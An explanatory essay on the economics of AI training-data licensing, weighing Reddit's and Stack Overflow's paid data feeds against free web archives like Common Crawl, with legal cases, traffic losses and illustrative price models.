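# Can text platforms keep selling training data to AI developers when web archives are free?

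## What is sold, what is free, and what sets the price

Large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by processing enormous amounts of text. Much of that text comes from websites where the public posts, usually without pay, such as Reddit, a network of discussion forums, and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In 2023 both companies began asking AI developers to pay for this text. Common Crawl, a small American nonprofit, copies billions of web pages and lets anyone download the copies for free.

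Paid data and free archives overlap, because a crawler can copy a public discussion as easily as any other page unless something stops it. A developer deciding whether to pay therefore has to consider what the paid version adds. Selling also carries a risk for a platform such as Reddit, because a chatbot that draws on its text may leave users with no reason to visit the site.

### The feed and the archive

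A data licence is a contract in which a platform lets an AI developer use its text for a fee. The buyer usually receives the text as a live feed through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software request data from another's. Stack Overflow sells its feed, OverflowAPI, by subscription, and advertises more than 58 million questions and answers, feedback from users and moderators, and a continuous supply of new posts. By May 2026 the advertised count had passed 83 million, according to *Stack Data Licensing*, an entry in a third-party catalogue. The feedback shows which of several answers programmers found useful, a judgement the developer might otherwise have to pay people to make.

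Licences also limit what buyers can do with the data and how long they can use it. Reddit's Public Content Policy of May 2024 forbids licensees to use posts that users have deleted, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024). Reddit's buyers must also agree not to build a competitor or assemble user identities for background checks, according to Axios' *Reddit CEO* (2024). In *Ongoing community data protection* (2024), Stack Overflow describes its licences as recurring subscriptions and says that a partner who loses access must retrain its models without the data.

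Common Crawl offers a crawl archive, a collection of web pages copied by an automated program called a crawler. It has been building the archive since 2007, and the archive now holds more than 300 billion pages, with three to five billion new ones each month. The archive became one of the most important sources of AI training text after OpenAI published GPT-3, an early large language model, in 2020, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024). The foundation also warns against mistaking it for a copy of the whole web. The crawler favours domains that other sites often link to, English dominates, and a growing number of sites block the crawler. Common Crawl deliberately does little cleaning, so developers train on filtered versions. Nobody charges a licence fee for the archive, but turning it into usable training text costs money.

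### Three uses for text

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns from general text. Developers count that text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word, and training a leading model takes trillions of them. An article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, argues that licensing "does not scale" and that contracts therefore cannot replace the open web as a source of that much text.

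One platform's share of such a collection is small. If the average Stack Overflow post runs to 300 tokens, which is a guess, its 58 million posts would total about 17 billion tokens. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, put the "data wall", the point at which researchers run short of public internet text, at around 15 trillion tokens. Stack Overflow would supply roughly 0.1% of that, so developers seem unlikely to buy its data for volume.

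Post-training is later training on smaller, selected data that shapes how a model answers. Quality matters more at this stage. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, of the company Open Data Labs, observe that volume drives value in pretraining, while carefully chosen post-training data sells at a premium. A programmer's question with several ranked answers suits post-training well because it resembles what a chatbot's user will ask and how the chatbot should reply.

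Grounding means fetching current text when a user asks a question and basing the answer on it. Engineers call the usual technique retrieval-augmented generation. Stack Overflow signed a contract with Snowflake, a cloud data company, in June 2025. Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, said in BigDATAwire's *Bad Vibes* (2025) that the agreement was primarily for grounding and that Stack Overflow had different mechanisms for training.

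An archive updated monthly is poorly suited to grounding, because answering a question about software released last week requires text from last week. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas distinguish a corpus, a large body of text, from a stream, a continuous feed for which the seller charges by flow or access. A developer can reuse one copy of a corpus for many models, but a stream is useful only while it keeps arriving, so the buyer has a reason to renew. A single contract may cover all uses. The catalogue entry for Stack Overflow, for example, lists training, fine-tuning (a common form of post-training) and retrieval together, so it is hard to tell from the fee alone which use the buyer was paying for.

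### How the selling began

Twitter moved first, charging up to $42,000 a month for its API from February 2023, according to *Reddit and Stack Overflow ask AI devs to pay for data*. In April, Reddit introduced terms that treated training language models as commercial access requiring its prior approval, according to Search Engine Journal's *Reddit Follows Twitter's Lead, Announces Paid Access To Data API*. Stack Overflow made a similar demand that month. The first large contracts came early in 2024, when Google agreed to pay Reddit a reported $60 million a year, according to 404 Media's *Reddit*, and formed a partnership with Stack Overflow. In May, OpenAI signed up for OverflowAPI, ITPro reported in *OpenAI's deal with Stack Overflow*.

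Free access has narrowed since then. On September 30, 2026, Reddit announced that it would stop accepting requests for access to its public API on October 31 and close the API to all remaining public users in March 2027. It also said it would end its RSS feeds, which let software check a page for new items without logging in, on November 13, and gave large-scale scraping (automated copying) as the reason. Makers of bots and moderation tools can move to Reddit's own developer platform. Rijo (2026) reports in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* that Reddit will exempt only partners with written agreements.

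### Who owns the text

Users normally keep the copyright in what they write and grant the platform a non-exclusive licence, which leaves them free to license the same content to others. Under the terms of X (formerly Twitter), users "own [their] Content", as quoted by the law firm Davis Polk in *Recent District Court decision casts doubt on terms of use*. Reddit's 2023 API terms were based on the same assumption. According to The Decoder, they prohibited model training without the permission of "rightsholders in the applicable User Content".

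Stack Overflow's case is odder still because its users publish under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reuse the text on conditions such as crediting the author. Users cannot easily withdraw that permission. When some tried to delete old comments after the OpenAI deal, the company suspended their accounts and cited terms that make contributions "perpetually and irrevocably licensed to Stack Overflow", ABC News reported in *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit*. Chandrasekar put the number of protesters in the low hundreds.

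A platform can generally pass on to a paying customer the permission its users gave it to use their posts. It doesn't own the copyright in those posts, and it can't stop a writer from letting somebody else use the same words for free. But it does control the server that holds them. The buyer of a data licence is therefore paying mostly for convenient access to the text and the platform's promise not to sue them for taking it.

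The value of that promise depends on whether the platform could win a lawsuit. In the United States, federal copyright law overrides ("preempts") state-law claims that amount to copyright claims under another name. Two judges of the same federal court have applied this rule to platforms and reached different results.

X sued Bright Data, a company that scrapes posts and sells them. Judge William Alsup dismissed the suit in May 2024 and restated his reasons that November in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. He reasoned that X had disclaimed copyright in its users' posts and could not use a contract to regain the same power to exclude copiers. Allowing that would interfere with users' right to decide who copies their posts and with fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission. But the November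 order let X pursue a revised claim about the burden on its servers. X alleged that scrapers forced it to buy more than $100 million of extra capacity every year.

Reddit sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in June 2025 for allegedly scraping its site to train models. Reddit's claims included breach of contract, trespass and unfair competition, but not copyright infringement. Judge Trina Thompson held in March 2026 that copyright law did not preempt any of the claims, because Reddit alleged that Anthropic had not only copied content but also broken the user agreement and bypassed technical safeguards. Crowell & Moring's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* (2026) notes that she sent the case back to a California state court, and that how such claims will fare remains open.

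The judges disagreed about contracts, but both left room for claims about how a scraper got in and what it did to the servers. A developer who downloads an old Reddit page from Common Crawl has not accessed Reddit's servers and may never have accepted its terms. Reddit's promise not to sue therefore seems less valuable to that developer than to one who plans to crawl Reddit directly.

### The price ceiling

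The price ceiling is the most that a developer would rationally pay for a licence, given its free alternatives and its legal risk. It has four parts:

**Ceiling = (value with the licensed text − value with the best free text) + collection costs saved + expected legal cost avoided + value of denying the text to rivals**

The subtraction in the first part accounts for the free archives. However useful Reddit's text may be, a developer should pay only for its improvement over what the developer could get for free. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call public collections such as Common Crawl a "competitive baseline" and describe them as substitutes that limit private prices. Different text can also be a substitute if it covers the same material. Software manuals may answer the same question as a Stack Overflow thread, and a tenth explanation of the same error message probably adds very little to what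 a model learns. *Market Design for AI* (2026), an economic analysis of the market for training content, treats the correlation between different creators' content as a basic feature of that market.

Stack Overflow reports an internal test in which fine-tuning on its data raised one version of Code Llama, a programming model, from 37.4% to 55.3% "perfect" answers. The baseline model had other fine-tuning, but not on a free copy of Stack Overflow, and the test questions came partly from Stack Exchange, the company's own network of sites. The 18-point gain is some evidence that the text is useful for answering programmers' questions, but it doesn't measure how much better the licensed data is than the free copy. To set a maximum price, a buyer would want the same test run against a model fine-tuned on the archive copy.

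The difference also varies by buyer, since a dataset is worth less to a company that already holds something like it. After a year of licensed access, the buyer's best alternative to renewing could include everything it received during that year, in which case a second fee buys only the new posts. Stack Overflow's demand that former partners retrain without its data appears to address this problem. If the company can enforce the clause, a developer who leaves must pay to retrain, which raises the most it would pay to stay. To enforce it, Stack Overflow would have to find out what data went into another company's model, which is not easy from outside.

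A paid feed lowers collection costs because it arrives sorted and filtered. A developer working from raw web copies must strip out menus, duplicates and junk. Stack Overflow lists this preparation among the benefits for partners, along with "reduced legal risk".

The ceiling includes that risk as an expected cost, which is the probability of losing in court multiplied by the sum at stake. Only the part of the risk that the licence removes should count. For example, a contract for next year's posts does not by itself settle a claim over last year's copying. A cautious company may pay more than the expected cost, much as a householder pays more for fire insurance than the average loss from fire. *Market Design for AI* points out that when legality depends on the facts of each case, or on the judge, developers get little guidance in advance, and that this uncertainty affects risk-averse firms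 most.

The last part of the price, for denying text to rivals, is usually close to zero for platforms. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas find that most data licences are non-exclusive, including Reddit's with Google, although exclusive rights bring a higher price. They classify OpenAI's contract with the newspaper publisher News Corp as exclusive. Exclusivity would be worth little anyway for text that a rival can download from an archive.

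### The price floor

The price floor is the least that a platform should accept, given what the buyer's use costs it:

**Floor = advertising lost to displaced visits + cost of supply**

Sites funded by advertising depend heavily on referral traffic, the visits that reach them through links on other services such as search engines. An AI-generated answer displaces a visit when someone reads the answer and never opens the page it came from. Fagan (2026), a law professor, argues that publishers act rationally when they respond to this loss of traffic by blocking crawlers, restricting APIs or putting up paywalls. He says withdrawing content becomes sustainable once keeping it public returns less than it costs to produce, provided that enough people will pay for access. His threshold is for deciding whether to keep text open at all, but the same reasoning applies to a licence. If the fee does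 not cover the harm from the buyer's use, the platform is worse off for having signed.

The floor, the lowest price the platform will accept, should account only for visits lost because of the deal. If the developer could answer the same questions from free copies, the platform would lose those visits whether it signed or not, so they should not affect the floor. Being unable to keep non-payers out therefore weakens the platform's bargaining position. It lowers the ceiling, the most the buyer will pay, because the buyer has a better free alternative, and it lowers the floor because refusing to sell no longer protects the platform's visits.

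The buyer's purpose matters too. Using a few billion tokens of old discussion for pretraining probably loses the platform few identifiable visits. Grounding uses current posts to answer questions that might otherwise have brought people to the platform, though a link in the answer may send some of them back. Grounding is therefore likely to harm the seller most, and it is also the use for which the archive is the poorest substitute.

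The cost of supplying the data covers running the feed, removing deleted posts and managing the contract. It seldom includes paying the writers. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list 24 major data deals and count seven that compensate the people who created the data. Reddit's is not among the seven. The cost of coping with scrapers should also be left out if the platform would bear it without the deal. Moving a heavy user from scraping to a feed might even save the platform money.

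Price floors differ between platforms because the platforms earn money in different ways. Chandrasekar told BigDATAwire in 2025 that about three quarters of Stack Overflow's revenue came from hosting private knowledge bases for companies and a quarter from advertising on the public site. A company that earns nearly all its money from advertising has more to lose from each person who stops visiting.

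### A worked example

A deal is renewed only if the developer's ceiling price is at least as high as the platform's floor price. The figures in this example are invented, and the dollar amounts are annual. The developer expects the licensed text to be worth $20 million more to it than the best free text, and the platform's feed saves it $2 million in collection costs. Without a licence, it estimates a 5% chance of losing a lawsuit that would cost it $600 million. The contract is non-exclusive, so the ceiling includes nothing for keeping the text from rivals. A court ruling then cuts the chance of losing the lawsuit to 0.5%.

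| | Before the ruling | After the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Value added over the best free text | 20 | 20 |
| Collection costs saved | 2 | 2 |
| Expected legal cost avoided | 5% of 600 = 30 | 0.5% of 600 = 3 |
| Value of denying the text to rivals | 0 | 0 |
| **Price ceiling** | **52** | **25** |
| **Price floor** | **40** | **40** |

Before the ruling, any fee between $40 million and $52 million leaves both sides better off, and bargaining determines the exact amount. After the ruling, no fee benefits both sides, because the developer will pay at most $25 million and the seller loses $40 million by supplying the text. The seller should therefore refuse, assuming that refusing keeps those visitors.

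The ruling doesn't change how useful the text is. But more than half of the original ceiling was payment for protection against legal risk, and the developer no longer needs that protection. With these numbers, the deal fails once the chance of losing in court drops below 3%, because $22 million plus 3% of $600 million equals $40 million. It could also fail with the legal risk still at 5%, if better free text reduced the added value from $20 million to less than $8 million.

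A second platform, facing the same buyer but willing to accept as little as $10 million, would keep selling after the ruling. Its fee could be anywhere from $10 million to $25 million. Before the ruling, it might have asked for as much as $52 million.

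## The case that free archives and lost visitors will end the trade

The invented deal in the worked example collapsed because a court ruling made the text legally safer to take. Real deals could also collapse without such a ruling. Developers may stop paying because they can get the same text, or something nearly as good, for free (the substitution argument). Platforms may stop selling because AI answers built on their text draw away visitors and, in time, the people who write the posts (the self-damage argument).

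### Free substitutes for the buyer

A computer can copy a forum thread in a fraction of a second, even if people spent hours writing it. Once a crawl archive holds the thread, any developer can train on it without asking the platform. The free copy therefore lowers the most a platform can charge. OpenAI gave Common Crawl $250,000 in 2023, while Google reportedly pays Reddit $60 million a year. A donation isn't a price, but the gap gives developers a reason to ask why they should pay for a licence.

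A platform also can't take back what an archive already holds. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that *The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers*, Reisner's (2025) investigation for The Atlantic, found many New York Times articles still in Common Crawl's files more than two years after the newspaper asked for their removal. According to PPC Land, Common Crawl replied that it can't edit its archive files after publication without breaking them, so it instead leaves the affected pages out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. A platform that blocks the crawler today therefore withholds only its future posts. If it has added text at a steady rate for twenty years, the next year's posts will increase the total by only 5%.

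AI developers could also replace a platform's text with similar text from other sites. Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, told Reisner: "Whatever you're saying, other people are saying too, on other sites." He was talking about The Atlantic, and Reisner thought the remark showed little respect for original reporting, according to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl*. The claim fits some user-generated text better than it fits news. Hundreds of people have explained how to reverse a mistaken software update, but a reporter with a leaked document may be the only source for a story. The claim is a poor fit for other posts, such as an owner's account of six years with one model of dishwasher.

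Developers can also make their own synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another. A developer can have a model write thousands of programming questions and answers, run the code, and keep the answers that work. Nobody can check advice about a landlord or a knee operation that way, so synthetic data probably threatens Stack Overflow more than Reddit. It also does little for new subjects, because a model cannot accurately describe a product it has never read about.

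Chatbot companies can also train on their own users' conversations. A programmer who pastes in an error message, tries the suggested fix and reports that it failed has written something close to a Stack Overflow thread, and the company pays no platform for it. Some users will refuse to let a developer train on their conversations, and start-ups have few users. But the largest developers get more of this data every day, and their rivals can't download it.

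AI developers can replace licensed text with free text only if the free text is close enough in quality and freshness, and safe enough to use. Archived text takes more work to use, because developers have to recover the order of a thread and its votes from a raw web page. Freshness is a bigger problem. Common Crawl says that its crawler never logs in and obeys robots.txt, the file in which a website states which pages crawlers may copy. New posts will be missing wherever a platform blocks the crawler or requires a login. How much platform text the archive holds is a separate, empirical question.

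The legal risk of using free archives is also uncertain. Developers can be sued even if they take text from a nonprofit's archive. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the Times pointed out that Common Crawl contains at least 16 million unique records of its content. But in November 2024 a federal court dismissed a suit against OpenAI by the news publisher Raw Story, whose articles were allegedly in training sets that included Common Crawl. The court found that Raw Story lacked standing, meaning it had not shown a concrete injury that entitled it to sue.

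By these tests, the argument that free archives can replace purchased data is strong for pretraining on old posts, where developers want volume and can tolerate some messy data. It is weak for grounding, which needs very recent posts.

### Skrenta's principle

Skrenta also thinks AI should be able to "read the books" for free, telling Reisner that "the robots are people too." In 2023 he wrote to the US Copyright Office urging it not "to hinder the development of intelligent machines". He says publishers who object shouldn't have put their work on the internet if they didn't want it there.

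This principle concerns access and doesn't imply that prices will fall. Someone could think that Reddit's writers deserve payment and still predict that free copies will leave them unpaid. Someone else could agree with Skrenta that a machine may read any public page and still expect Google to pay for a sorted live feed. Even if machines have a right to read a page, its owner doesn't have to deliver it in a convenient form or keep it public.

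The principle also depends on what counts as public. Some news sites send the whole article to every visitor's browser, then run code that hides the text from non-subscribers. Reisner found that Common Crawl's crawler never runs that code, so it captures the full article. Common Crawl maintains that it does not go behind paywalls. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the publisher's server sends the crawler text that the publisher meant only for subscribers. There is no such ambiguity when a site withholds the text until the visitor logs in.

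Platforms can also act on Skrenta's answer to publishers by taking their posts off the open web if they don't want machines to read them for free. If enough platforms do so, the archive will gradually become a worse substitute for the text they sell.

### Lost visitors and the seller

For twenty years, publishers let Google copy their pages in return for readers. The Next Web's *Reddit may cut Google off from its content* describes this bargain as breaking. Google now places AI Overviews, which are short written summaries, above many of its search results, and its AI Mode answers questions in conversation. Both can replace visits to the Reddit threads they draw on.

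Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, has become the best-known critic of this arrangement. In August 2026 he said AI Overviews were hurting the web because they reduce people's need to visit the sites behind the answers (Kanchwala, 2026, *'AI Overviews Hurting The Web Ecosystem'*). By October he was complaining that Google's AI Mode "does not drive traffic" (Southern, 2026, *Reddit CEO Says Google's AI Mode 'Does Not Drive Traffic'*). He told investors that month that visits from search engines were falling by more than a million a week on average, and that Reddit planned to require sign-ins for most of its content to deter scraping (Reuters, 2026, *Reddit Puts Logged in Experience First As Google AI Hits Traffic*).

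When a platform loses visitors, its advertising revenue suffers first. *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Reddit earned $847 million from advertising in the third quarter of 2026 and $48 million from other sources, including its data licences. If the licences cost Reddit more than about $1 in every $18 of advertising revenue, it would be better off without them.

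The damage to contributions would take longer. Most people who arrive from a search engine probably read one thread and leave, but a few come back, join and start answering questions. If a chatbot answers them first, the platform loses some future contributors and the new posts they would have written, which an archive can't supply. Reddit appears to take this risk seriously. In September 2025 it was proposing a partnership in which Google would encourage its users to become active contributors to Reddit's forums, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit in Talks to Strike Next AI Content Pact With Google* (2025). Reddit would have little reason to ask for that if it cared only about the fee.

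On Reddit's earnings call in July 2026, Huffman also gave investors a reason to worry less about lost visitors. "People don't want a summary of Reddit; they want Reddit," he said, adding that the company was not building for "drive-by traffic". If he is right, the visitors Reddit loses to AI answers are mostly those who earn it the least money. Rijo reports that people who log in and use the app bring in more than 80% of what Reddit earns from its audience.

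### Does the licence cause the loss?

Only visits lost because of the deal should count towards a platform's price floor, so the argument that selling data damages the platform holds only if the licence itself is driving people away.

The timing doesn't fit the simple claim that licensing itself drove people away. Reddit signed its contract with Google early in 2024, and CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025) found that Reddit's traffic had surged since the Google and OpenAI deals. The serious complaints came in 2026. The surge doesn't prove that the deals helped, since Google may have ranked Reddit highly for other reasons.

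Google's ordinary search rankings are another possible cause. *Reddit Continues To Decline* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Reddit now appears for fewer and fewer queries. A site that appears less often loses visits even when no AI answer is on the page. PPC Land reported that a search specialist named Gabe noticed the ranking trouble overlapped with the renewal period for Reddit's Google contract, though that may be only a coincidence. Google also released a broad ranking update in May and a spam update in June.

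AI summaries don't depend on a licence either. Google draws on pages from across the web, including pages whose owners it has never paid. Digiday explains that Google's crawling for AI overlaps with its crawling for search, so a publisher that opts out of AI Overviews risks its place in the rankings. Kanchwala cites a Pew Research Center study which found that such features cut traffic nearly in half. Google disputes the finding and says clicks remain stable. Even if Pew is right, the summaries would reduce a platform's traffic whether or not it had licensed its data.

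Scraping can do similar damage. Figures from the internet company Cloudflare for July 2025 show that Anthropic's crawlers copied 38,000 pages for each visit they sent back to a website, while OpenAI's copied 1,091. Reddit licenses its data to OpenAI and is suing Anthropic. The ratios cover the whole web, so they don't measure Reddit's traffic precisely, but they show that a developer can take a lot of text and send back very few readers without signing a licence.

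The evidence so far therefore points more to Google's search products than to the data licence. The self-damage argument would be stronger if the buyer used the licensed feed to answer questions and had no other way to get current posts. Ending the contract would then make the chatbot's answers worse and give people a reason to return to the platform.

### Buyers leaving or sellers refusing

If the trade ends mainly because developers can use free archives instead, they will offer less at each renewal and eventually let contracts lapse, while platforms keep advertising their data. If it ends mainly because platforms lose visitors by selling their data, platforms will turn down developers who still want to pay.

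Events in 2026 look more like the second ending. In July, the Wall Street Journal reported that Reddit had discussed blocking Google from using its posts for AI while the two companies negotiated a contract renewal, according to TechSpot. Reddit then said it would test a version of its site open only to logged-in users. But threatening to leave is also an ordinary way to ask for more money, and Reddit said its approach to the talks was "doing what's best for Reddit", in a statement quoted by EMARKETER's *Reddit reportedly weighs ending Google content licensing deal*. The login test also has purposes besides defending against AI, including better advertising targeting, according to *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026). It would be clearer evidence if Reddit rejected a fee that covered its losses from the deal.

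The two arguments can't both fully apply to the same text. If an archive already supplies a thread just as well, licensing it does no extra harm, so the platform might as well accept a small fee. If licensing the thread does cause harm, the developer must be getting something it couldn't get elsewhere, and it should be willing to pay for that. The arguments fit together better if free archives push down the price of old posts, while the prospect of losing visitors makes platforms reluctant to sell new ones.

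A platform that refuses to sell its data may not do so permanently. An effective login wall would keep new posts from both the archive and scrapers. After a year or two the free copy would be noticeably out of date, and the platform could return to the market and charge more.

### Too few buyers

Reddit's data licensing is vulnerable because it has only two main customers, Google and OpenAI. Google reportedly pays $60 million a year, or $15 million a quarter, which is about 31% of the $48 million that Reddit recorded as other revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If Google stopped buying, Reddit would find it hard to replace that income, because few companies train leading models and Reddit is in legal disputes with two possible customers, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity, as *Reddit CEO says chatbots are not a traffic driver* notes.

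Having few buyers also weakens the platform's bargaining position before any of them leave, because each buyer knows the platform has almost no one else to sell to. If Google stopped paying and its products didn't get noticeably worse, OpenAI would have a good reason to ask for a discount. The platform's position could instead improve if OpenAI valued having text that Google lacked, but Google's models would keep what they had already learned from past copies.

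Google is an unusual buyer because it supplies visitors as well as money. Late in 2025 Huffman agreed that it was "pretty close" to say that half of Reddit's visits came from Google and half were direct. Reddit's shares fell 9% on the day of the Journal's report, according to Quartz (2026), although Google's fee is only about 2% of Reddit's annual revenue. Investors were probably more worried about losing Google's visitors than its payments. A smaller platform that got most of its income from two licences would have to worry about the payments too.

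## The case that licensing will last, and the view that the law decides

Huffman disputes that Reddit has almost nobody else to sell to. On Reddit's earnings call of July 30, 2026, an analyst asked him whether there were more buyers for its data than Google and OpenAI. "Of course," he answered. He said more and more people had shown interest over the past year, for different uses and at different scales, and called this "an expanding marketplace". He didn't name any of the new buyers.

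If he is right, buyers want something that the archives don't hold, and the trade could outlast the archives. Others think the trade's survival depends on the law. In their view, developers buy licences mainly to avoid being sued, and will stop buying once courts rule that copying is lawful.

### A feed is more than its text

Huffman told investors that Reddit's posts are "not commodity content". Buyers of a commodity, such as wheat, choose the cheapest seller. He listed four uses for the posts: training, post-training ("to teach models how to talk"), grounding, and a search index, which is a catalogue that helps a system find the right threads before fetching them.

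The votes, replies and deletions in a feed matter most after pretraining. Suppose six people answer a question about a leaking boiler. The votes rank their answers, and a developer can train a model to prefer answers like the higher-ranked ones. The replies show how people ask follow-up questions and correct each other. The buyer learns from the deletions which posts to stop using. An archive holds the page as it stood on the day the crawler visited. If the best answer came a week later, or the author of the top answer withdrew it because it was dangerous, the archived copy won't show that.

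Huffman also said that the deals "aren't binary". A platform could sell its posts for grounding but not for training, or accept new users in place of some of the money. He described training, ordinary search links and AI Overviews as "independent decisions". That is doubtful for Google, because a site that opts out of AI Overviews risks its search ranking, but more plausible for a buyer without a search engine.

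*Knowledge as a service* (2024), by Stack Overflow's managers, similarly argues that nothing can substitute for human knowledge, "even with synthetic data", and that the business depends on a community that keeps creating new and relevant content.

Both companies also praise their old posts, but this helps their case less, because an old copy of a post stays useful for as long as the post does. Chandrasekar described Stack Overflow to MLOps Community as an "amazing corpus of cumulative information". Huffman said on the July call that much of Reddit's content is "timeless", and gave parenting advice and film reviews as examples.

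### Why fresh text suits a subscription

A former buyer can keep using its old copy, so the most it would pay to renew is the value it would lose as that copy goes out of date.

To take invented figures, suppose a complete and current copy of a platform's posts is worth $10 million a year to a developer. If the posts are mostly timeless, last year's copy might be worth 10% less, so renewing is worth up to $1 million. If they are mostly about new software, prices and products, the old copy might be worth 80% less, and renewing up to $8 million. The owner of timeless text should therefore ask for a large sum at the start, because the buyer may not come back, while the owner of text that dates quickly can charge every year.

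Subscriptions also suit developers that want future posts. Nobody knows how many people will be posting on a forum in five years, or how good their posts will be. A developer that paid for five years in advance would bear the whole risk of a decline. An annual fee lets the developer cancel, which gives the platform a reason to keep its community active.

Grounding also makes payment per use possible, because the platform can count the requests. Each answer may replace a visit to the platform, so a fee per request rises as more visits are lost. Under a flat fee, a chatbot that doubled its audience could replace twice as many visits for the same fee.

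But a developer charged per request could store a popular thread and answer the next thousand questions from its own copy. To prevent this, the contract would have to forbid storage or charge for each answer, and only the developer can count the answers. Pretraining is even harder to meter, because the model doesn't look the text up again after training. AI labs that train on Stack Overflow's public posts pay a "blanket fee", according to *Stack Overflow is remaking itself into an AI data provider*.

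### When people stop posting

A live feed is worth little if people stop writing. Programmers asked 1,304 questions on Stack Overflow in July 2026, down from 207,000 in March 2014, according to Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026). The figures come from Stack Overflow's public data tool. At that rate, the site would gain fewer than 16,000 questions a year, adding less than 0.1% to its stock of more than 24 million.

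The site is also losing some of its best writers. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland tracked 24,304 contributors over 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate (The News International, *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds*, 2026).

Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes Stack Overflow's senior vice-president of community, who says predictions of the company's demise "confuse a change in how people access knowledge" with the disappearance of the knowledge itself. This is a fair defence of the old posts, but web archives can also hold those posts.

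The company's better reply is Stack Overflow for Agents, which entered public beta in June 2026. It lets coding agents, AI programs that write and test software, search the site's answers and add new ones. According to Tech Times' *Stack Overflow for Agents Enters Beta* (2026), checks by several agents and reputations tied to user accounts are meant to keep bad fixes out. The agents' contributions could replace some of the missing questions. But an AI developer already has a record of any fix its own agent found, so it would be paying only for what other companies' agents had learned.

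Reddit is in a stronger position. In July, Huffman counted 26 billion posts and comments, a billion of them added since the first quarter, or growth of about 4% in three months. Jen Wong, Reddit's chief operating officer, called the collection "extremely vast and fresh" in an interview for *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026). But the count doesn't show how many of the new posts came from people. Huxiu reports that software developer Pieter Levels complained that promotional bots have taken over Reddit. If he is right, the feed could keep growing while becoming less useful.

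The argument also depends on developers who don't pay being unable to scrape the same new posts. In Reddit's *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Huffman, asked about the company's lawsuits, said its job was to protect its data for its business, its users and "our paying partners". Those partners would have less reason to renew if their rivals got the same posts for free.

### A licence as insurance

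In the earlier worked example, protection from lawsuits made up $30 million of a $52 million price ceiling. People who see licences as insurance think real deals are much like this. They expect fees to rise and fall with the legal risk of copying, and to disappear for old text that courts let anyone use.

Rights holders add that AI companies owe the money and that the law should make them pay it. In *Consent and Compensation*, Pasquale and Sun (2024) argue that most AI firms don't pay the people whose songs, images and books their models need. They think this is unfair, and also harmful because it could destabilise the "knowledge ecosystem" that AI relies on.

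When the UK government consulted on four options for copyright and AI, 88% of respondents wanted AI companies to license copyrighted works in all cases, according to *Dream machine* (2026). The figure is a poor guide to public opinion because respondents chose to take part, and people with works to protect had the most reason to respond.

In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) propose paying copyright owners in proportion to what their works contributed to the AI's output. They measure each contribution using cooperative game theory, which offers rules for sharing a joint gain according to what each member adds. In their experiments, the method identified the sources most relevant to a piece of generated artwork.

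This argument is awkward for Reddit because it doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts or share its licence fees with them. If developers owe payment to the people who wrote the text, paying Reddit doesn't settle what they owe. Platforms could address this by passing on part of the fee to their users.

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) points out that the insurance view is also partly circular. One factor in a US fair use case is harm to the market for the work, and a market for AI licences may count. Having such a market therefore helps the copyright owner in court. But if the copying is fair use, developers don't need licences and the market can't develop. A developer that signs a licence to avoid one lawsuit may give copyright owners better evidence of a market in the next.

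### What the economic models assume

*Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, April 2024) analyzes how copyright law changes the bargain between one content owner and one AI developer. In its model, the owner first decides how much to invest in quality. The two then negotiate over training, the developer builds its AI, and both sell to the public. Training on the content lowers the developer's costs, but it also lets some customers get the content from the AI without buying it, which Gans calls leakage. He assumes that the developer can already obtain the content without the owner's help.

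In this model the law affects who pays, but not whether the developer uses the content. The two sides agree to its use whenever the developer gains more than the owner loses. Suppose training on the content is worth $20 million to the developer and costs the owner $8 million in lost sales (the figures are invented, and quality is held fixed). With copyright, the owner can refuse, and two equally strong bargainers settle halfway between those figures, at $14 million. Without copyright, the developer uses the content and pays nothing.

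If leakage instead cost the owner $30 million, an owner with copyright would refuse to sell, while one without it would have to pay the developer $25 million to leave the content alone. Gans concludes that copyright makes society better off in this setting, because owners who expect to be able to charge will invest more in quality.

The $8 million and $20 million are a price floor and a price ceiling, but the zero fee applies only if the developer already has access, which is a reasonable assumption for a thread in Common Crawl. If the platform can keep next month's posts behind an effective login wall, a developer that wants them must pay regardless of copyright law. Gans' result therefore supports the insurance view for archived text but is compatible with Huffman's argument about the feed.

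By September 2024 Gans had removed the negotiation from the model. He reasoned that developers train on too many works to bargain with every owner, or even to tell what each work contributes. The version that appeared in the Journal of Law and Economics in 2026 keeps this assumption, according to its abstract. In the September model, full copyright brings damages so high that the developer uses none of the content, while no copyright lets it use everything. With the cost curves Gans chose, society does better without copyright when

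**γ > r² ÷ 2(1 − r)**

Here γ measures how strongly good content lowers the cost of training, and r is the average probability that an AI customer can get an owner's content through leakage. The value of γ must exceed 0.025 if r is 0.2, but 1.6 if r is 0.8, so the case for free copying weakens quickly as AI becomes a better substitute for the original.

Gans prefers a third rule, under which developers could train on everything but would afterwards owe lost profits to any owner whose losses passed a set threshold. He describes this as insurance for creators. The rule would also limit what a platform could charge for legal protection. The platform could no longer threaten to stop the training, so a developer would pay no more than the damages it expected to owe, plus a premium for certainty.

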